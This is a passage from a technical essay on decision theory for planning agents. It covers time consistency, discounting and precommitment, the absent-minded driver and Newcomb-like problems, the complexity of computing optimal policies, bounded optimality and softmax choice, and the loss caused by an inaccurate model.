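where E_σ[U ∣ hₜ] is the average utility of continuing with σ after hₜ, and likewise for π. The right-hand side is positive, so π′ would have been better than π at the start, which contradicts the assumption that π was optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe the result as well known, and state it in both directions: with perfect recall, a policy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

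In the problem of getting exactly one payoff, a payoff on the first pull lowers the chance of success from 0.6075 to 0.45. A second safe pull is still the agent's best choice, and the policy already prescribes it.

An agent that replans at every step does as well as one that keeps to its original policy. The first action of any best plan attains the maximum in the backward induction formula, so an agent that always takes such an action follows an optimal policy. It may break ties differently from the stored policy, but its expected utility is the same. Replanning also covers histories that the stored policy would never produce. If the goal is as many payoffs as possible and θ = 0.8, a policy that pulls the risky lever twice is optimal even if it prescribes the safe lever after S0. If a fault made the agent pull the safe lever first, an agent following the stored policy would choose badly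 on the second pull, but a replanning agent would not.

Conditioning matters because other ways of updating can make an agent abandon a good plan. An agent that correctly starts with θ = 0.8, but lets one miss lower its estimate below 0.55, will switch levers and lose 0.05 payoffs on average. Brian Skyrms argued more generally, in an argument summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that any agent that plans to update other than by conditioning will, in some specially built series of choices, pick a strategy that is sure to do worse than another.

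### Does the policy have to come first?

Ortega and Braun object that subjective expected utility requires an agent to have its optimal policy before it has interacted with the environment. They call such a policy "a very risky bet", because the designer uses a lot of resources before there is any evidence that the model is adequate. In his thesis, Ortega gives a stronger version of the objection, in which the designer must compute the entire policy in advance.

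The stronger version requires too much. Over ten pulls of the levers, a full policy covers 349,525 situations, and the agent will face only ten of them. An agent that replans can leave each choice until it arises without losing anything. To compare its first actions, it still has to value the possible futures, and doing this exactly can take as much work as finding the whole policy. But it can start with rough estimates and refine them later, when most of the possible histories have been ruled out.

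Even if the agent replans, the model P already determines the agent's predictions after every history, so the original policy already allows for anything the agent learns from an observation. If the model gives the risky lever a 0.3 chance of paying out, regardless of what has happened so far, the agent will replan before every pull and choose the safe lever every time. Replanning therefore relies on the model just as much as following the original policy does, and relying on the model is safe in a known environment.

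### Discounting that restarts from the present

The proof used the same utility function at the start and after hₜ. Some forms of discounting change the utility function as time passes. Suppose a payoff counts in full if it comes now, half if one step from now, and a third if two steps from now. The agent can choose a payoff of 5 at time 1 or 8 at time 2.

| Judged at | 5 at time 1 | 8 at time 2 |
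|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 8 × 1/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| Time 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 8 × 1/2 = 4 |

At time 0 the agent plans to wait for the 8, but at time 1 it takes the 5. It has learned nothing in between, and the environment is deterministic.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to weights that depend on how far away a date is. Strotz might look forward to champagne next September 26 because it is a birthday, and a weight given for that reason stays the same as the day approaches, while a weight based on distance changes. Let w(d) be the weight of a payoff d steps away, with w(0) = 1. At time 0, a payoff at time 2 counts w(2)/w(1) times as much as one at time 1, and at time 1 it counts w(1)/w(0) times as much. For the plans made at different times to agree whatever the payoffs, these ratios must be equal, and so must the ratios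 for all longer delays. Hence w(d) = γᵈ for some γ, the single fixed discount of the previous section. In the example, the ratios are unequal (2/3 and 1/2).

Weights attached to calendar dates cause no reversals, whatever their pattern. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which uses a version of Hutter's agent for a known law, gives the example weight t⁻ᵝ for date t, with β greater than 1. If β = 2, the next step counts a quarter as much as the current one at date 1, but 83% as much at date 10, so the agent becomes more far-sighted without revising its plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also attaches weights to dates, and rescales the values at each step. The rescaling multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking.

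A moving horizon has the same effect as restarting the discount. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that an agent's plans are consistent if it has a fixed lifetime, but not if it always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, suppose a prize grows by 1 at every step until the agent collects it, and the agent counts only what it receives at this step and the next. At every step the agent will plan to collect the prize at the next one, so it will never collect it.

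Suppose the agent can also take 2.6 at time 0. A naive agent turns this down because it expects to wait for the 8, but it later takes the 5, which was worth only 2.5 at time 0. Strotz proposed two better strategies. One is precommitment, in which the agent removes the option it would later switch to or attaches a penalty to it, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens. Here, a fine of just over 1 for taking the 5 would make the agent wait for the 8, so it would never pay the fine. Strotz practised a milder form, choosing to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine despite the lost interest.

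The other strategy, consistent planning, is now better known as sophisticated choice. The agent works backwards but judges each later choice by the weights it will have at that point. It foresees that it would take the 5, so it accepts the 2.6.

A resolute agent sticks to the plan and waits for the 8, although at time 1 it would rather have the 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this makes sense, since choosing against one's preferences seems to contradict the idea of a preference, and anyone who values keeping to a plan should count doing so as part of the outcome. The objection has less force for a machine, because a designer can have the program look up a stored policy and never compare the 5 with the 8 again, which amounts to precommitment. The designer still has to decide that the weights at time 0 are the ones that count. Strotz regarded a person over time as "an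 infinity of individuals", so he saw no neutral way to settle this for people.

Theorists who reject the independence axiom are the main defenders of resolute choice, because preferences that violate it can reverse even without discounting. For example, the risk-weighted chooser with r(p) = p² values Allais's certain $500,000 at 1 and Gamble 2 at 0.9901, and so plans to take the certain prize. If the choice comes only after an announcement that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, the gamble offers $2,500,000 with probability 10/11. It is then worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, against 1 for the certain prize, so the chooser now wants to gamble. Peter Hammond showed that only agents who maximise expected utility and update by conditioning can be sure of following through on whatever plan they first thought best. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen answer by rejecting Hammond's assumption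 that the agent is a sophisticated chooser.

### The absent-minded driver

The policy π′ in the proof changes only what the agent does after one history. A forgetful agent may be unable to do this. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who sits in a bar, planning the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). At an exit, the driver cannot tell which one it is or remember having passed another.

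The only deterministic policies are always to exit, which is worth 0, and always to continue, which is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between the two deterministic policies would not help, because it only averages 0 and 1. The gain comes from randomising separately at each intersection, which gives the driver some chance of continuing at the first and exiting at the second. With a reliable memory, the driver would get 4.

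The dispute is over what the driver should think on reaching an intersection. Every trip passes the first one, and under the best policy two-thirds of trips reach the second, so Piccione and Rubinstein give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver now picks a new p, to apply here and at any later intersection, the expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

This is 1.6 for the original p = 2/3 but 1.8 for p = 1/3, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. The only policy that passes this test is to exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff at the bar is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the original plan's 4/3.

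The conflict disappears if the driver takes the behaviour at the other intersection as given. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is also worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal policy always passes this weaker test, but they consider both ways of reasoning plausible and neither universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations and that there is no paradox or inconsistency.

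A designer should judge the driver's policy by its expected payoff as calculated at the bar, before the trip starts. The average taken at an intersection counts twice the payoff of any trip that passes both intersections, although the driver collects it only once. Piccione and Rubinstein think it obvious that the driver should commit to the best initial plan. They suggest that expected utility fails at the intersection because "being at the second intersection" depends on what the driver did at the first, so it isn't a state in Savage's sense.

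### Environments that respond to the policy

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because of imperfect memory. An agent's decision can also be correlated with something outside the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such cases as worlds with several pieces that are approximately the agent, such as copies of it or good predictions of what it will do.

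The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a version with smaller numbers, in which the predictor responds to the agent's policy. If the policy takes one box with probability q, the opaque box contains 10 with probability q and is otherwise empty. The transparent box contains 5.

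| Policy | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box (q = 1) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Even chance (q = 1/2) | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always both (q = 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But a policy that takes one box with probability q earns 5 + 5q on average, so the best policy always takes one box, even though the best act given that policy is to take both.

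No single law Q can describe this, just as none could describe the rock-paper-scissors opponent who has read the agent's program. After the same empty history and the same act of taking both boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on the policy, so the designer needs a separate law for every policy. Choosing the policy with the highest expected utility still makes sense, but the proof of dynamic consistency fails, because changing the policy at one point can change probabilities everywhere else. The Bellman optimality equation also fails, because the best policy is worth 10, while the best act under that policy is worth 15.

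Randomising can also become strictly better. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent's policy, and the agent gets 10 if it is in the other city. Always choosing the same city is worth 0, while choosing each with probability 1/2 is worth 5.

Ordinary environments can have some of this structure. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying cautious self-driving cars. Once other drivers know that a car always drives carefully, they cut it off more often. If it drove carefully only on randomly chosen days, they wouldn't know which days those were and would treat it the same every day. Environments can also respond to what an agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes an environment that runs a copy of the agent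 to determine how it would act if all its past rewards had been zero.

If the predictor instead guesses the act itself, with a fixed accuracy, a single law seems to be enough. With 99% accuracy, the opaque box is full 99% of the time when the agent takes one box and 1% of the time when it takes both. But evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether to use these probabilities to make the decision. Everitt and colleagues model the contents of the box as a hidden state that is correlated with the agent's action but not caused by it. Evidential decision theory uses these probabilities because it treats the action as evidence about the state. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the state had before the action, which Everitt and colleagues set at one half.

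| Theory | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that Savage's framework cannot properly express the problem, because it requires probabilities for the outcomes of each act and does not determine which of the two sets to use. This matters even if the predictor is not very accurate, since with these prizes the evidential recommendation changes once accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

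If we judge a theory by how much utility it gets, neither evidential nor causal decision theory always succeeds. The evidential agent gets the most utility in Newcomb's problem, but not in a problem where a parasite makes people fond of cats. There it refuses to stroke a kitten because stroking would be evidence of infection, even though it would not cause one. Many philosophers reject this standard and think that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational even if it leaves you poorer. In a 2009 survey, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that both theories misrepresent the causal structure of the problem.

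When an agent acts over several steps, evidential decision theory has two versions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that may meet a kitten later and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that considers its whole policy sees that it would not stroke the kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy and skips the doctor, while an agent that considers only its next action goes to the doctor. Causal decision theory does not divide in this way, because it never treats the agent's own actions as evidence.

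Under either theory, the agent also has reasons to restrict its later choices or information. A causal agent will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, provided it can sign before the prediction. An evidential agent will avoid looking into the opaque box, because it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents. The best policy is to take one box even after looking, but an agent that chooses its acts one at a time won't follow that policy.

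Agents that learn by trial and error have the same difficulty. Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate and the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is best given the policy itself. Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Damascus problem, for example, only the even mixture is ratifiable, and a learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate cannot converge to it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that settles on it earns 5 a round, half of what a designer could have secured by fixing the one-box policy in advance.

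## How much computation does the best policy take?

A designer who wants to fix the best policy in advance first has to find it. With an exact model and a finite horizon, backward induction can always find it in principle, but the number of decisions to solve can grow exponentially with the horizon. Finding the policy takes far less computation if the environment has a small state that the agent can see. If the state is hidden and the horizon is infinite, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value.

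### Counting the decisions

Let Z be the number of actions times the number of observations. Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by Z, so the agent could face one decision at the first step, Z at the second and Zᵗ⁻¹ at step t. Ortega adds these up:

C = 1 + Z + Z² + … + Zᵀ⁻¹ = (Zᵀ − 1)/(Z − 1)

To check the second equality, multiply the sum by Z and subtract the original sum, which leaves Zᵀ − 1. Two pulls of the levers give (16 − 1)/3 = 5 decisions. Ortega's example is an agent with two actions and two observations that acts once a second for a minute. Counting one operation per decision, finding its best policy takes

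C = (4⁶⁰ − 1)/3 ≈ 4.43 × 10³⁵

operations. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 14 billion years.

Comparing whole policies would take far more computation than backward induction. With two actions and c decisions, there are 2ᶜ deterministic policies, so two pulls give 32 policies to compare, while backward induction solves only the five decisions. The computation that backward induction still needs is due to the size of the problem itself. A utility function over 60-step histories can be any table of 4⁶⁰ numbers, and a method that skipped some of them could miss the best history.

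A Markov decision process with a Markov reward needs no such table. With S states, A actions and T steps, there are S × T decisions. Each requires averaging over at most S next states for each of the A actions, so the total work is roughly S² × A × T. If the goal is exactly one payoff in 60 pulls, adding to the state whether there have been zero, one or more than one payoffs leaves at most 3 × 60 = 180 decisions. Ortega concludes that any rigorous use of expected utility must rely on strong assumptions of this kind about the domain.

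### Models with a visible state

A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps at most polynomial in the length of the input. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for a finite MDP is P-complete. This holds for a finite horizon and for discounted or average rewards over an infinite one. The input must list every state, action and transition probability, and a horizon of T steps adds T to the input's length, rather than the number of digits in T. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, so parallel processors probably can't speed them up dramatically. Deterministic MDPs are easier, and parallel computers can solve them very fast.

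One polynomial method for discounted rewards is linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The designer looks for the values V(s) with the smallest sum such that, for every state s and action a,

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (sum over next states s′ of Q(s′ ∣ s, a) × V(s′)).

The optimal values V* are the smallest solution to these inequalities. V* satisfies them, and any other solution is at least as large in every state, because applying the Bellman formula to it repeatedly never raises its values and converges to V*.

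Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older polynomial algorithms for linear programming may perform more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. OpenAI published such an algorithm on 24 November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. Applied to the inequalities above, it solves every finite discounted MDP in strongly polynomial time, even when the discount is part of the input. Earlier results of this kind required a fixed discount or a deterministic MDP.

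Policy iteration has no such guarantee. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed deterministic MDPs with at most two actions per state on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Successive policies in these examples correspond to consecutive binary numbers. The examples need a discount extremely close to 1. On deterministic MDPs, the designer can avoid this exponential growth by switching only one action per round, the one with the largest predicted improvement.

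All these bounds depend on the number of states, which can be enormous even when the environment has a short description. For example, an environment made up of sixty on-off switches has 2⁶⁰ states, or more than 10¹⁸. Martin Mundhenk and colleagues point out in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

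### Models with a hidden state

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent observes the state only partially and the horizon is no longer than the input. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would make all of these problems solvable in polynomial time. They include every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so such an algorithm would prove that P = NP.

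Nobody has shown that this is impossible. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*, posted on 4 November 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow still listed P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved. A week earlier, OpenAI had refuted a related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, with a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some positive c, where n is the number of variables. Lower bounds on planning that assume the hypothesis are no longer supported, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's results don't depend on it.

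With an infinite horizon, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every finite, exactly specified model with hidden states and every number q, whether some policy achieves an expected value of at least q. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits Omid Madani and colleagues with proving this in 1999 for all the main ways of scoring an endless series of rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the intuition that even finitely many states have infinitely many probability distributions over them, so the search for a good plan may never end. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), it is still undecidable whether an agent can reach a goal with more than a given probability when its memory must be finite but can be any size.

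For discounted rewards, undecidability affects only exact answers. Backward induction over the first n steps gives the best overall value to within a known margin, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the best overall value differs from q, a large enough n shows which is larger. If they are equal, the margin never reaches zero, so the calculation never ends. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* therefore overstates the result when it says that finding near-optimal solutions to discounted problems is also undecidable.

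*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a more general version of this positive result. The environment may depend on the entire history and can have infinitely many states. Its law must be a computable probability measure, the discounts must be computable and have a finite sum, the rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and there must be finitely many actions and observations. Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, some computable policy comes within ε of the best value after every history. An exactly optimal policy is limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but there may be no way to compute when it has settled.

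A program cannot always find an exactly optimal action, because two actions may tie. It can compute their values to any number of digits, and if the values differ, enough digits will show which is higher. If they are equal, either action is optimal, but no number of digits can confirm the tie. An agent that accepts a small loss can stop once the values are close enough.

Even a computable policy can take too much computation to find. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled to run from 0 to 1, rewards after the first 51 steps contribute less than 0.005. A designer who wants to come within 0.01 of the best value can ignore them, but with two actions and two observations at each step, the remaining tree still has about 1.7 × 10³⁰ decision points.

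### Chess and checkers

A chess player who knows the rules, and even how the opponent chooses moves, still has to calculate the best move. Such a calculation can take years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers, and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their computers had been working on the problem, on and off, since 1989, even though the rules were known from the start.

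Such a solution protects a player against every opponent, but it may not be the best policy against a known one. For example, a program that can always secure a draw may pass up a risky line that would beat a particular weak player. Kalai also reports a new polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with chance moves and perfect information. But its running time is polynomial in the size of a game whose positions are listed one by one, and chess has too many positions to list.

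### Small worlds and logical omniscience

Savage was aware of this difficulty. He wrote that it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply the "Look before you leap" principle to a whole life, and he contrasted it with the proverb "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which means leaving some choices until they arise.

Savage's solution was to confine attention to a "small world", in which it is feasible to consider every contingency before choosing. He could give no criteria for selecting a small world, and thought the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience, on which people agree fairly well in practice. Binmore, in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), complains that modern Bayesians ignore this restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), also takes the axioms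 to apply to optimal choices only in small worlds.

The choice of small world can change the decision. If utility is the number of payoffs, a designer can treat each pull of a lever as a separate world, because what one pull adds doesn't depend on the others. This fails if the goal is exactly one payoff in two pulls. The risky lever is more likely to pay off on the first pull, so a designer who considers that pull alone would choose it. But a policy that starts with the risky lever achieves the goal with probability at most 0.52, compared with 0.6075 for the policy that starts with the safe lever.

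Even in a small world, the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Savage illustrates this with π. Someone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could state its ten-thousandth digit on demand. Suppose you can win a dollar by naming that digit. Before calculating, you might reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 and pay a few cents to use a computer. In Savage's framework, the digit is the same in every possible state, so the correct answer has probability 1 from the start and the computer is worth nothing.

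The same applies to an agent that knows its environment. Its history and probabilities don't change while it thinks, and P and U already determine the expected utility of every policy. The theory therefore can't be used to determine how much computation the agent should devote to working out that utility.

### Approximation and bounded optimality

Ortega describes three reactions to these computational demands. Many economists treat perfect rationality as an idealisation that still captures important parts of real behaviour. Most engineers treat it as a "gold standard" to approximate. Others look for a new theory that accounts for the computation needed to find a solution.

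Engineers can simplify the problem until an exact solution is possible, or search only part of the tree. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give examples of both, including linear control problems with normally distributed noise, and Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves from sampled continuations. Approximation keeps the original goal but doesn't guarantee reaching it. The expected utility criterion also gives the designer no rule for when a better approximation stops being worth the extra computation. The agent could reason about that too, but this reasoning also takes computation, and Ortega notes in his thesis that there is no principled way to stop the regress.

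Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in 1995, avoids the regress by ranking programs instead of decisions. For a given machine, let π_ℓ be the policy that results from running program ℓ on it, including any delays while it calculates. The designer should choose

ℓ* = the program ℓ, among those the machine can run, with the highest EU(π_ℓ).

Suppose the goal is exactly one payoff and the machine can't store the result of the first pull. The best program pulls the safe lever twice and succeeds with probability 0.495. With one bit of memory, the best program reaches 0.6075. Each program is optimal for its machine, and neither has to calculate how long to run.

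This no longer guarantees that the agent acts on the best policy, and the designer's search may be just as impractical. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers hidden-state problems with a finite number of steps, in which the policy must have a small description. Finding the best such policy is NP^PP-complete. The class NP^PP lies within PSPACE, so the problem is no harder than finding the best policy of any size, but it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

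### Charging for information

Ortega and Braun change the quantity that the agent maximises. The agent starts with a default policy π₀ and pays for moving away from it. For a single choice among options x with expected utilities U(x), it chooses the probabilities π(x) that maximise

sum over x of π(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × (sum over x of π(x) × log(π(x)/π₀(x))).

The second sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far π is from π₀. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The positive number α sets the trade-off between information and utility, so when α is small, each unit of information counts heavily against utility.

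To find the maximum, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(α × U(x)) / K,

where K makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for U(x) and substituting the result turns the objective into (1/α) × log K minus 1/α times the relative entropy between π and π*. The first term is constant, and the second is smallest when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is a softmax policy if π₀ treats all options alike: better options get higher probabilities, but none is ruled out.

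For a single pull with θ = 0.8 and a default of choosing either lever with equal probability, the result is:

| α | Chance of pulling the risky lever | Average payoff | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.733 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.798 | 0.653 |
| no charge | 1 | 0.8 | 0.693 |

An agent can follow such a policy without examining every option. It draws candidates from π₀ and accepts a candidate x with probability exp(α × (U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility it could get. The first candidate it accepts has exactly the softmax distribution. Ortega and colleagues tested this search on a million policies, with utilities that were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. As α increased, the number of policies inspected grew roughly in proportion, while the gains in utility diminished. For α = 100, the formula gives about 200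 inspections and an average utility of about 0.99. A larger set with the same spread of utilities would take no more inspections.

The saving depends on the assumption that checking a candidate's utility takes constant time. If the candidates are policies for a long interaction, calculating the expected utility of even one may require adding up an enormous number of terms. The information cost is also only a proxy for computing time. It is log 30 ≈ 3.4 for picking one of 30 equally likely chess moves with certainty, whether the choice is obvious or takes a year of analysis. Ortega's thesis acknowledges that the formal relationship between probability distributions and computational resources is not understood. The method also gives up the highest expected utility, because a finite α always leaves some chance of choosing a worse option unless one option has a probability of 1 under π₀ or all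 are equally good.

### Axioms for an entropy bonus

Softmax policies are common in reinforcement learning, usually with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives both from axioms. Let q(a) be the value of action a, including the future. An agent that chooses by softmax has

π(a) proportional to exp(β × q(a)), and V = (1/β) × log(sum over a of exp(β × q(a))),

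where β plays the role of α. V equals the average of q(a) plus the entropy of π divided by β.

This conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which would make the value of a random choice equal to the average value of its options. Pitis therefore applies their axioms only to randomness in the environment, with deterministic policies. Choices have their own axioms:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
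- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

Together with dynamic consistency, discounts below 1 and at least three actions, these axioms hold exactly when the formulas above hold for some positive β. Pitis also assumes that the usual Bellman relation extends to later choices. The softmax form follows from the first axiom. If ψ(d) is the ratio for a difference of d, comparing three actions gives ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The second axiom then determines the entropy bonus. Pitis concedes that this axiom is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it.

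With an even default policy, relative entropy is a constant minus entropy, so Pitis's agent and Ortega and Braun's make the same single choice from the same values. For the two levers with β = α = 4, that choice has an average payoff of 0.733. Ortega and Braun's agent subtracts an information cost and values the choice at 0.705, while Pitis's adds an entropy bonus and values it at 0.878, more than the 0.8 from always pulling the risky lever. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose, compared with having nature impose the same lottery. That ability can be valuable to an agent whose estimates may change, but it adds nothing to the payoffs of an agent that already has the best policy for a known environment.

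The first axiom also makes behaviour depend on how the designer lists the actions. If a second button operates the same safe lever, the chance of pulling the risky lever at β = 4 falls from 0.731 to 0.576, although the agent can't do anything new. Pitis accepts that the axiom fails for similar or correlated actions. The agent still needs the value of every action, so the bonus doesn't remove the need for planning. Pitis proves that a higher β never lowers the actual return, so a designer with unlimited computation who cares only about the original rewards has no reason to stop at a finite β.

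## What happens when the model is wrong?

Even an agent with unlimited computation can only find the policy that is best according to its model. That policy is actually the best one if the model is exact, but if the model is wrong, the agent may get less than it expects, less than it could have had, or both.

### Visible and hidden errors

Suppose utility is the number of payoffs in two pulls, and the agent is certain of a value of θ. The agent then gives the risky lever the same probability of paying off whatever has happened so far.

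| Believed θ | True θ | Policy chosen | Payoffs expected | Payoffs obtained on average | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | risky lever twice | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | safe lever twice | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | risky lever twice | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The error in the first row soon becomes noticeable. Two misses in a row have a probability of 0.64, but the model assigns them only 0.04. Over twenty pulls, the agent would collect about four payoffs instead of the sixteen it expects. The agent won't react, because no observation can change a belief it is certain of, but a designer who looks at the records will see that something is wrong.

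In the second row, the agent gets the 1.1 payoffs it expects. Like the earlier agent that gave the risky lever a 0.3 chance, it tests only its predictions about the safe lever, which are correct, so it will never find its mistake in its records. A pessimistic mistake about an option can last forever because it keeps the agent from trying that option, whereas an optimistic one leads the agent to try it and get evidence.

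Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs, though they may still be false. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the idea to work by Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993.

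In the third row, the error is visible because the agent gets 0.6 fewer payoffs than it expected, but no other policy would have done better. An error in the model lowers the true expected utility only if it changes which policy ranks highest, which here means putting θ on the wrong side of 0.55.

### A bound on the damage

Small errors in the model can do only limited damage, and we can calculate the limit using the total variation distance between the model's probability distribution and the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If a lever pays with probability 0.2 and the model's probability is 0.8, the distance is 0.6.

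Suppose that utility lies between 0 and 1 and that, after every history and action, the model P's prediction of the next observation is within ε of the environment law Q in total variation. For any policy π, EU(π) is the expected utility calculated with Q at every step. Replacing Q with P at the last step, then at the last two steps, and so on until P is used at every step, turns EU(π) into SEU(π).

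Each replacement changes the result by at most ε. When we replace Q at step t, the probabilities of reaching each history hₜ stay the same, because the earlier steps still use Q. The expected utility after each possible observation also stays the same, because the later steps already use P. Only the weights on the possible observations change. They weight numbers between 0 and 1, so the average moves most if the number is 1 for every observation whose probability rises and 0 for the others. It then moves by exactly the total variation distance, which is at most ε. With T replacements,

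|SEU(π) − EU(π)| ≤ Tε for every policy π.

Let π̂ be the policy that the agent chooses because it has the highest SEU, and let π* be the policy with the highest EU. The agent's loss is

EU(π*) − EU(π̂) = [EU(π*) − SEU(π*)] + [SEU(π*) − SEU(π̂)] + [SEU(π̂) − EU(π̂)].

The first and last brackets are at most Tε each, and the middle one can't be positive, because π̂ maximises SEU. The loss is therefore at most 2Tε. By the same reasoning, a policy whose SEU exceeds another's by more than 2Tε is also better in the true environment.

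With a single pull, the loss can reach 2ε. This happens if the model gives each of two levers a 0.5 probability of paying, but one really pays with probability 0.5 + ε and the other with 0.5 − ε, and the agent picks the worse lever.

For long interactions, the bound Tε is too loose. It exceeds 1 when T > 1/ε, but two utilities between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. We can get a better bound by imagining the model and the environment running side by side, with the same actions for as long as they return the same observations. We can arrange the random draws so that the observations match at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. All T observations then match with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so the two expected utilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is about 0.63, whereas Tε is 1.

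### The simulation lemma

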